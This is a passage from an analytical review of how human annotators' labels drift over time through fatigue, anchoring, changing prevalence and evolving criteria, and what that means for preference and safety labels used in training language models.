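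Average run length rose over the same period, from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the students, Annotators B and C, who also produced more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch onward. Annotator A's trend was weaker and less regular. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the annotators were working on autopilot.

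The study found no link between speed and agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement dropped sharply in the fifth batch, after the students had stopped getting faster. Tweets on which all three agreed took about as long as tweets on which they disagreed.

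The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labeled a tweet at the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline cases similarly. They also compared the labeling dates with the university calendar and found that the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, while the seventh ran up to the end of the semester. The students spread their work over more and more days, and by the seventh batch the average gap between the first and last label was over 20 days.

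### Were the students working together?

The paper says the students labeled independently, without access to one another's labels. The timestamps cast doubt on that for the 901 tweets. Of the tweets that all three students finished within an hour of each other, they finished 88% within a minute of each other. Two people whose pace differs by one second per tweet will be a minute apart after 60 tweets, so three people are unlikely to stay that close over hundreds of tweets unless they keep waiting for one another. They may well have sat together and discussed the tweets, or copied answers, even if the software hid the labels.

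The pattern of agreement also suggests conversation or copying rather than similar energy levels. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap between labels exceeds a minute, and is no lower for gaps of several hours. If similar energy levels explained the high agreement, tweets labeled 20 minutes apart should have nearly the same kappa as tweets labeled 20 seconds apart. The group with intermediate gaps has only 120 tweets, so its kappa is less certain.

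This matters for the main result because the students worked close together in time mostly at the start. In the first two batches, the average gap was less than a day. If they labeled many of the early tweets together and most of the later ones alone, much of the fall in kappa may be due to the end of the joint sessions. These three students might have reached a kappa of around 0.65 from the first day if they had worked alone. Abdulmumin and colleagues have released the timestamps, so other researchers could test this by checking whether agreement still falls from batch to batch among tweets labeled over a day apart.

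They recommend short labeling windows and, where possible, live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. If conversation produced the high agreement, live sessions would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate, and the second and third labels on each tweet would add little information.

Even if the students never spoke to each other, kappa could not show whether any one of them had changed, because it measures agreement across the group. One student might have become careless while the other two stayed the same, all three might have changed in different directions, or the later tweets might have been harder. The researchers found little difference in agreement between short and long tweets, but length is a poor measure of difficulty when students disagree mainly about whether an ironic or indirect remark is negative or neutral. None of the students relabeled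 their own earlier tweets, which would have directly tested whether their judgments had changed.

The run lengths are the only evidence here about individuals. All three students labeled the same tweets, so a change in the mix of tweets does not easily explain why B and C changed more than A. A change in criteria might explain it, since a student who began to call most borderline tweets neutral would also produce longer runs. The late averages of 1.7 to 1.9 are also only a little above the 1.62 expected if the final labels (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) were in random order.

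### Accuracy within a 15-minute session

Changes in an individual annotator's judgments are easier to see when every item has a known answer. CIFAR-10H is a collection of human labels for 10,000 tiny photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object or animal, such as a truck or a frog. According to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), which introduced the data, each crowd worker labeled 200 images in about 15 minutes for $1.50, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check.

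*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compares each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 of the 2,571 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the drops. The average worker was right 94.9% of the time, and at that accuracy, chance alone would produce a drop this large in perhaps one of the 2,571. Most of the 18 probably got worse, although scores vary more by chance among less accurate workers.

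That is 0.7% of the workforce. The count also covers only people who got worse, and some others may have improved by as much.

Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 workers for their experiments because their accuracy changed in distinct ways. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered completely. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These curves show that a person can lose concentration within minutes and sometimes regain it. They are not typical, because the researchers selected these workers for their drift.

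Worker 1004 also shows how attention checks can miss a lapse. This worker passed nine of ten checks despite mislabeling most of a run of about 20 images. With one check every 20 images, a lapse of that length would include only about one check.

The paper's purpose was to build a system that decides, image by image, whether to trust a person or a computer. With simulated workers who followed the three curves, a version that tracked changes in the person's accuracy outperformed one that treated it as constant by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. For a second experiment, on chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of drift from a study of radiology residents over the working week. When scaled to a realistic range of accuracy, the drift was too small to change the system's decisions, so they amplified it. The gains in that experiment are therefore weak evidence of how much real radiologists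 drift.

The image task is also very different from comparing chatbot responses. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports CIFAR-10H response times, most of them between one and two seconds. A rater comparing two long chatbot responses may need several minutes, has no fixed answer to aim for, and does this work for days.

### Months of crowd work

The largest study of long-term labeling, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in quality. It analyzed about nine million annotations from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's answers. The description task ran for nine months and the others for three.

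| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked answers also cut their time per answer by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. Anyone who treated speed as a sign of carelessness would have wrongly flagged them.

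Accuracy here meant agreement with a majority of other workers, so a shift in everyone's standards might have gone unnoticed. Hata and colleagues tested for that by sending 15,000 descriptions and answers to new workers six months later. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time, so the crowd's standards hardly changed for simple factual questions about pictures.

Some workers put in less effort over time without becoming less accurate. About 7% of those describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, drifted toward generic sentences that would fit almost any picture. The sentences were true, so the workers kept scoring well. A preference rater could do something similar by always choosing the longer response, if the longer response is usually the preferred one.

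The result also covers only people who stayed. Hata and colleagues looked at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which was 657 of the 2,674 people describing images. In a follow-up experiment, they randomly assigned workers to a task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on attention checks. The stricter requirement did not make people more accurate, but it made them leave. Of 267 workers who faced the strict rule and could see their score, 200 quit once it fell below the threshold. The average stays high if struggling workers leave, and people on Mechanical Turk can stop whenever they are tired, while a rater on a vendor's schedule may not be able to.

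Research on decision fatigue in other professions is divided. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, mostly from healthcare. One of them analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, did not find the effect in a national telephone service for medical advice. They note that most of the supporting studies searched old records for patterns without registering a prediction in advance. Those patterns could have other explanations, such as different kinds of cases arriving late in the day.

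### Judging long responses

Studies of raters who read long model responses are few and small. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. The stories were 400 to 600 words long, and the students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, or roughly two to seven hours for all 60. The researchers tracked these times to look for fatigue and found that each student kept a steady pace.

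That is only mild evidence against fatigue, because a person can read at the same speed while taking in less. Agreement between the students doesn't help show whether they tired either, because it had almost no room to fall. They picked the same story 53.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* lists fatigue among the possible reasons for the low agreement, along with differences in taste and stories of similar quality.

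*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.03 to 0.08 per hour in side-by-side preference labeling, depending on the labeling method. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the higher rate would lower it by 0.64 over an eight-hour day. Such a large drop is hard to believe of trained annotators, so the figure deserves little weight.

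In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Nobody in the study was known to be tired, so this figure is a baseline for ordinary inconsistency. As a rough guide, ignoring ties, someone who favors one response with 80% probability each time would match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If their consistency, a_t, halved before the second session, the 80% would become 67% and the match rate would fall to 60%. In a sample of 75, chance alone commonly moves the rate by about five points, so a study of that size could easily miss a rater whose consistency had halved.

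Haste can affect preference labels without any fatigue. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that their 300 participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Each person judged only ten pairs, too few to study fatigue, but they still tended to skip the later parts of responses. If raters under time pressure skip even more, their criterion weights will change, with a good opening counting for more and a mistake near the end for less.

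### Working conditions

Paid raters often work under conditions likely to tire them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Many respondents get an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour.

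Some of the material is distressing. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler and vice-president of a labelers' association, describes spending whole days looking at images of dead bodies without mental health support, and people working 20 hours a day. In court cases against Scale AI, a large labeling company, workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide and murder. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but told reporters it warns workers about sensitive topics in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and a support hotline.

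These accounts are good evidence about working conditions but weak evidence about how those conditions affect labels. People who answer a union's survey may have more complaints than those who don't, and neither source compares labels made under bad conditions with labels made under better ones. Some of the problems would also lower label quality without causing drift. For example, in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A rater who doesn't understand the task is likely to be inconsistent from the first day.

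Workers' reports also cannot show how strain would change the labels. It might add random error, push raters toward a default, or shift the preferences of a whole workforce in one direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize. To distinguish these effects, a vendor would have to show raters some of the same pairs early and late in a shift, and again after a rest.

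## Anchoring: the influence of earlier items and suggested answers

Even a rested and careful rater may judge a response differently depending on what came before it. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier item, number or suggested answer on a later judgment. Psychologists call a shift toward the earlier item assimilation and a shift away from it contrast.

Suppose a rater scores chatbot responses from 1 to 10. An excellent explanation of compound interest gets a 9. The next response, a plain summary of a news story, gets a 5, although the rater would have given it a 6 on its own. The summary looked worse next to the explanation, which is called contrast. On another day, a muddled recipe gets a 3, and the next response, a decent cover letter, gets a 5 instead of a 6. The rater started from the 3, adjusted upward and stopped too early, which is called assimilation. Both scores are one point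 too low, so you can't tell from the error alone which effect caused it.

Neither effect has to cause drift. If the influence lasts for one or two items and the order is random, it raises some scores and lowers others. It causes drift when the items raters have recently seen change in a consistent direction, for example because the model keeps improving.

### Measuring the influence of the previous item

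Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, use a regression to tell assimilation from contrast:

score_t = β0 + β1 × score_(t−1) + β2 × reference_t + error

Here score_t and score_(t−1) are the same rater's scores for the current and previous items. The reference is usually an expert's score for the current item, used as a proxy for its true quality. If the previous item has no influence, β1 is zero. A positive β1 suggests assimilation, and a negative β1 suggests contrast. For example, if β1 is 0.1, an item scores 0.3 points higher after an 8 than after a 5.

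The method works best when the items are in random order. If a batch begins with responses from a weak model and ends with those from a strong one, good items tend to follow good items. β1 can then be positive even if raters ignore the previous item, unless the reference scores are accurate enough to correct for it. Lenient raters cause a similar problem because they give high scores to both the previous item and the current one. Mathur and colleagues dealt with this by putting each rater's scores on a common scale or, for tasks with two labels, by controlling for how often the rater used each label.

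A negative β1 can also come from the gambler's fallacy. A rater who has marked four responses in a row as unsafe may feel that a safe one is due, without comparing the responses.

### Order effects in labeled text

Mathur and colleagues applied the regression to four sets of labels from crowd workers. In one task, workers read about two events and decided which had happened first, and they tended to avoid repeating their previous answer. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, if a worker had a 50% chance of giving an answer after giving the opposite one, that chance fell to 36% after giving the same one. In another task, where workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the corresponding drop was from 50% to 46%. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy would both produce this pattern, and these data can't be used to tell which one caused it.

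If raters comparing two chatbot responses also avoid picking the left-hand response twice in a row, randomizing which response appears on the left turns this bias into noise, as it does when tired raters default to one side.

In the third task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The researchers found no reliable order effect for any single emotion. One possible reason is that workers gave six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion. The sample was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

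The fourth set is the only one with machine-written text, though it came from 2013 translation systems. Workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, and the order effect was reversed. For good workers, β1 was 0.03, so a previous score 10 points higher raised the current one by about 0.3 points. The effect faded as they worked, from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale. Among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, β1 was 0.19 and didn't fade.

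In these data, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. The gap is small, but averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced it only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. There were only 12 fixed orders, so part of the gap may also reflect which translations happened to follow good or bad ones.

Mathur and colleagues expect the average score of each translation system to be fair, since the order was random. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, which matters to anyone who trains an automatic scoring system on them. The same would apply to a reward model trained on such scores. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the biases differ between workers and cancel out in the average.

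Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, did use separate random orders. Three annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), and two of them rescored 250 of the texts four months later. Their second scores correlated only moderately with their first (0.58 and 0.42). In an interview, one annotator suggested a reason. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have, which amounts to a contrast effect.

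That is one person's impression, and the researchers didn't test it. The low correlations also partly result from how they chose the texts. Of the 250, they picked 220 because one annotator's score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Such texts are likely to have many careless or unlucky scores, which would change on a second reading whatever the order.

Gailit and colleagues cite earlier evidence of order effects, including work by Beck and colleagues (2024) on hate speech and offensive language. They also cite Mathur and colleagues for an effect on ratings of emotional intensity, but that is the task in which Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect. Researchers don't always adjust for order, even when they have reason to expect an effect. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators disagree about offensive language, acknowledges that it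 does not account for item order.

Results from exams are mixed too. Three earlier experiments on doctors' assessments of trainees found moderate contrast effects (Cohen's d of about 0.6), but *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* found none in its filmed performances.

### When a category becomes rare

The mix of items over a session can also change people's judgments. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. For half the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and remained there.

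Students who saw a constant mix judged the same colors in the same way at the beginning and the end. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change was in the middle of the range, where the color was ambiguous. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, and they found it in all seven of their studies:

| Study | Students | What happened to the mix | Result |
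|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | "Blue" widened |
| 2 | 39 | Same fall, with a warning in advance | "Blue" widened |
| 3 | 91 | Same fall, with some students instructed or paid to be consistent | "Blue" widened |
| 4 | 37 | Same fall, sudden for some students | "Blue" widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | "Threat" widened |
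| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | "Unethical" widened |

In the third study, instructing some students to judge the same color the same way each time did not weaken the effect. Other students got the same instruction and a chance at a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The effect on them was about 30% smaller than with no instruction, so students could apparently resist it a little when they had a reason to try.

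The seventh study most resembles labeling chatbot responses, because the students read short texts and applied a standard. Each student acted as a member of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals of about 25 words each. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

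### Why the effect sometimes reverses

The students in Levari's experiment never found out whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online with 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiment. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and missed even some that were clearly blue. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed about the same both times, so the change was in their threshold for saying "blue". In the terms used earlier for pass/fail labels, this is a change in severity rather than consistency.

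Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Suppose a rater correctly labels 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 responses are harmful, the rater makes 50 false alarms and misses 50 harmful responses. If only 40 are harmful, the same rater makes 96 false alarms and misses four. Feedback would then push the rater toward saying "harmful" less often, even though their accuracy hasn't changed.

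The tendency to miss rare things is the better established of the two effects. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review studies that found it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners. It can occur without feedback if people already know the target is rare. The widening effect is robust for colors and sounds, where there is no clear standard. Of three studies of matching photographs of faces, one found the effect, one found a small version and one found no change. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a weak widening effect that was not statistically significant.

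A direct replication of a related result failed. Devine and colleagues (2022) had reported that young women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common in a series of images. Svoboda and Metskas (2024) reran the experiment for Clearer Thinking, a group that replicates psychology studies, with 201 women instead of the original 419. The effect was about a seventh of the original size and not statistically significant. Svoboda and Metskas attribute the failure to the design, which included few bodies of ambiguous size, and don't count it as strong evidence against the hypothesis. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the original study used the same design and found an effect ten times its standard error, which should still have been detectable with half the sample.

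### Labeling harmful responses as they become rarer

Developers train models to produce fewer harmful responses, so raters looking for harmful responses may see them become rarer, as Levari's students did with the items they were looking for. Suppose an early batch of 1,000 responses contains 200 harmful ones and 200 borderline ones. A rater flags all the harmful responses and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 250 responses. Months later, a batch of the same size contains 40 harmful responses and 200 borderline ones. If the rater's idea of "harmful" has widened and they now flag half the borderline responses, they flag 140 responses. The flagged share has fallen from 25% to 14%, but it would have fallen to 9% if the rater's standard hadn't changed. The developer would underestimate its progress, and most of the flagged responses would be borderline.

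If raters instead behave like the people who received feedback, they will start to miss harmful responses. The model will then appear safer than it is, which is the worse error for safety.

Which of these happens probably depends on the instructions and on what raters know. A vague question, such as whether a response is offensive, resembles the research proposals, so widening seems more likely. A precise rule, such as whether a response gives a working recipe for a particular poison, leaves fewer ambiguous cases. Telling raters that harmful responses are now rare could make them miss more. Many raters get feedback on only some labels, a situation not covered by the experiments. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing in cases with known answers and giving feedback on those, but they hadn't tested whether this would hold the threshold steady.

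Another option is to add old items to keep the mix more constant, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates each day how much of the content people see on an online platform breaks its rules. Language models label samples of the content, and the operators keep checking those labels against a gold set. A model that labels each item separately is not influenced by the previous item. But if people keep adding labels to the gold set as violations become rarer, their changing standard could still affect the results.

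### How an order effect becomes drift

Contrast with the previous item is brief, but a rater may also compare each response with the general standard of recent work. As a simple model, suppose that:

score = quality − 0.5 × recent average

The recent average is the average quality of the responses the rater has seen lately. Early in a campaign it is 4, so a response of quality 6 scores 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. Weeks later, the model has improved and the recent average is 6, so the same response scores 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3.

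Random order still helps within a batch, because one rater may see a response after a run of weak ones and another may see it after a run of strong ones, and these differences cancel out. But neither random order nor hiring more raters can cancel the rise from 4 to 6, because every rater's recent average goes up as the model improves.

The developer would also see only half of the model's progress. An average response scores 4 − 2 = 2 in the early batch and 6 − 3 = 3 in the later one, so a two-point improvement in quality appears as one point. Growing leniency would make the improvement look larger than it is.

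The recent average would not affect a side-by-side choice because, like severity, it shifts both scores by the same amount and cancels out. If the rater compares the response of quality 6 with one of quality 5, the scores are 4 and 3 early in the campaign and 3 and 2 later. The gap is one point both times, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the rater still picks the better response 73% of the time.

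Ratings of how much better one response is than the other don't have this protection. As responses become more alike, raters may start to choose "much better" for differences they would once have called slight. In the *Llama 2* data, the share of pairs with a strong winner still fell, so any such shift was too weak to hide the trend.

The 0.5 is only for illustration, and the regression on the previous score would be a poor way to estimate it. If raters compare each response with the average of the last 200, the previous response makes up only 1/200 of that average. Its share of the effect is 0.5/200, or 0.0025, which is too small to detect in most datasets. A study can therefore find no effect of one item on the next even though the raters' reference point is moving.

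A better test would give two randomly chosen groups of raters the same 50 responses, mixed with weak responses for one group and strong responses for the other. Levari and colleagues' experiments have a similar design and show that people's standards can shift with the mix within a single session. They don't show how far standards move over months, or whether raters eventually stop adjusting. Habituation to a model's style is a separate process because it can change what raters value even if average quality stays the same.

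### Suggested answers

Some labeling systems could show the rater an answer suggested by a language model. Randomizing the order of items doesn't remove this kind of anchor if every rater sees the same suggestion for the same item. The suggestion would pull their labels toward the same answer and make the raters agree more.

Gailit and colleagues also had GPT-5 score their Estonian texts, which gives an idea of which labels might shift. The model's scores correlated with each annotator's at about 0.6 to 0.8, roughly as well as the annotators' scores correlated with one another. But GPT-5 often gave high subjectivity scores to news stories that quoted people's opinions, which the annotators saw as factual reports of what someone had said. For one short story, its score differed from the human average by 70 points.

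The annotators had finished before GPT-5 scored the texts. Suppose they had seen its scores first and moved 20% of the way toward them. For a story that GPT-5 scored at 80, two annotators who would have given 5 and 25 on their own would now give 20 and 36. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16, so they appear more reliable even though both scores have moved toward the model's mistake. If the company later switched to a different model for its suggestions, the labels would change again even if the annotators' own views had not.

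An experiment can measure the pull of suggested scores by randomly assigning raters to see a suggestion of either 40 or 60 for the same response. If the two groups' average scores differ by four points, the pull is 20% of the gap between the suggestions. To find out whether the pull lasts, the experimenter would remove the suggestions and compare these raters with others who had never seen any. A lasting difference would be drift in the strict sense.

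Feedback experiments provide indirect evidence that outside information can keep influencing people after it stops. In Lyu and colleagues' study, 12 beginners looked for cancerous blood cells with feedback, and became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%. After the feedback stopped and the share returned to 50%, they remained just as reluctant throughout the next 120 images. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar carryover in judgments of skin lesions.

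Misleading information can also affect judgments. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2012) that gave people false feedback to make them think they had missed more targets in a visual search than they had. The participants then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Feedback comes after an answer and a suggestion comes before it, so the two may affect judgments differently. The carryover in the blood-cell study also occurred within a session of about an hour, so it provides little evidence about campaigns that last for months.

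## Changing criteria, and telling drift from learning

A lasting change in a rater's labels may mean that the rater has become better at the job. Drift is hardest to tell from learning when the rater's criteria change. In that case the criterion weights (w_t in the formula for paired choices) shift, so some features of a response count for more or less than they used to.

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to mark down padding but not length in itself, and in week six a rater begins to reject most long responses. The rater may have forgotten that length alone isn't a fault. Or they may understand the rule better, having noticed that the long responses they used to accept were mostly padding. If the guidelines didn't mention length at all, the rater may have formed an opinion about it only after reading hundreds of long responses. In all three cases the rater penalizes length more than before,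 and the labels could be identical.

But the company's response should depend on why the rater's labels changed. A rater who has forgotten the rule needs to read it again. If the rater has understood the rule better, the early labels need fixing. If the rater has formed a new opinion, the company has to decide whether to adopt it.

### Criteria that people discover by grading

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool that helps software developers write automatic checks for a language model's output, and watched nine experienced developers use it for about an hour each. Most worked on a task in which the model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets.

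The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. In the formula, adding a criterion raises a weight from zero, and reinterpreting a criterion moves its weight to a slightly different feature.

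One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier grades. A rater who does this will score well on intra-annotator agreement even though their opinion has changed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in longer sessions, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs could change them again. If so, criteria are especially likely to keep changing in labeling campaigns, since each batch comes from a newer model. But hour-long sessions with nine people can't show what happens over ten weeks. The developers were also free to set their own standards, whereas paid raters usually have guidelines.

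*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) used an earlier term, "concept evolution", for a person's changing idea of the category they are labeling, such as spam. In a 2016 conference talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi reported that nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time on average.

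For six of the nine experts, significantly more items moved from one category to another than moved back. Random error should produce about as many changes in each direction, so these six had probably shifted their standards. This is better evidence of drift in the strict sense than the developers' comments, although the experts were not judging model outputs.

The test needs a fair number of changed labels to work. Zamaraeva and colleagues applied a version of it to 80 repeated items per annotator in their study of "rather than". One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which suggests random error. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it. Two changes are too few to show a direction, because both would go the same way half the time by chance. Even if all of an annotator's changes went in one direction, there would have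 to be at least six to reach the usual 5% significance level.

### What followed

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for criteria drift in nutrition advice and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after reading a model's response. The criteria changed, and they converged because all three groups' later criteria dealt with features of the response. Experts added criteria when they saw errors and ordinary users when they noticed gaps, but the language models did neither.

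This convergence could be a problem in a long campaign. If raters take their criteria from the responses they see, they may never think to penalize a failing that all the responses share, such as not asking the user to clarify.

Other researchers now change criteria on purpose. Some training methods have a language model score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a fixed rubric stops separating good responses from bad ones as the model being trained improves, so newer methods rewrite the rubric during training. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) often added criteria requiring evidence, which were missing from the original human-written rubrics. A developer can look up when such a criterion was added and how it was worded, which is seldom possible when a rater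 changes their mind.

Even a rubric with fixed wording can change in use. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift and proposes measuring it on a fixed set of responses:

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

With human raters, the measure would miss uniform changes in severity and count random error as drift. A rater who began scoring every response two points lower would be much harsher, but the correlation would still be 1 and the measured drift 0. The two annotators who rescored Estonian texts after four months would have drift values of 0.42 and 0.58, but much of that may be due to carelessness or luck.

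Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, estimated the weights that raters gave to different criteria. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two sessions, usually a few weeks apart. Six of the ideas in each session came from an AI system, and the seventh was a human-written idea that appeared both times. Participants scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The authors then regressed the overall score on the eight quality scores to estimate how much each quality counted.

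The weights did not change significantly between sessions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the researchers kept their priorities while their scores drifted. The claim about priorities is only partly secure, because the researchers also supplied the quality scores. Someone whose idea of "original" had changed would give different originality scores, but the weight on originality could stay the same. The claim about drift is weaker, because the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time but the increase was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of drift.

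### The same texts before and after practice

Practice can also improve a rater's judgment. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues that people had edited. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and 15 were teachers, parents or adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

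Five people labeled each dialogue, so the 25 annotators repeated 150 different dialogues between them. The table shows agreement on those 150, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two people's lists of techniques overlap.

| Group | Between annotators, before | Between annotators, after | With own earlier labels (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
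| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

Annotators often disagreed with their own earlier labels. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the experts learned from the work, since agreement among them rose while agreement among the non-experts stayed flat. But the experts' agreement rose by only 0.02, and the overall rise was not statistically significant. Each dialogue had only two expert annotators, one from each profession. There were no correct answers to compare the labels with, so the experts may have come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

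The total number of labels barely changed (1,821 before and 1,816 after), but annotators used the vague category "Liking" 25% less often and the more specific category "Labeling" 46% more often. They may have learned to draw finer distinctions, although they could also have formed a new habit.

The annotators' own impressions don't settle whether they were drifting or learning. They became faster and more confident, but they rated their performance lower in the final workload assessment than in the first. Markiewicz and colleagues think this may be typical of learners who have started to notice their own mistakes.

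They also tested whether the later labels were more useful to a language model. With 30 labeled dialogues in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they scored the model against labels that the same annotators had given to the main batch, so the result shows that the later labels were more like those from the middle of the project than the first ones were. That would also be true if everyone had drifted in the same direction. A question-and-answer session held after the first 30 dialogues, before the main and final labeling, may also have changed how people applied the categories, although it avoided specific examples.

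### One reader over ten months

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) followed one person for longer. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

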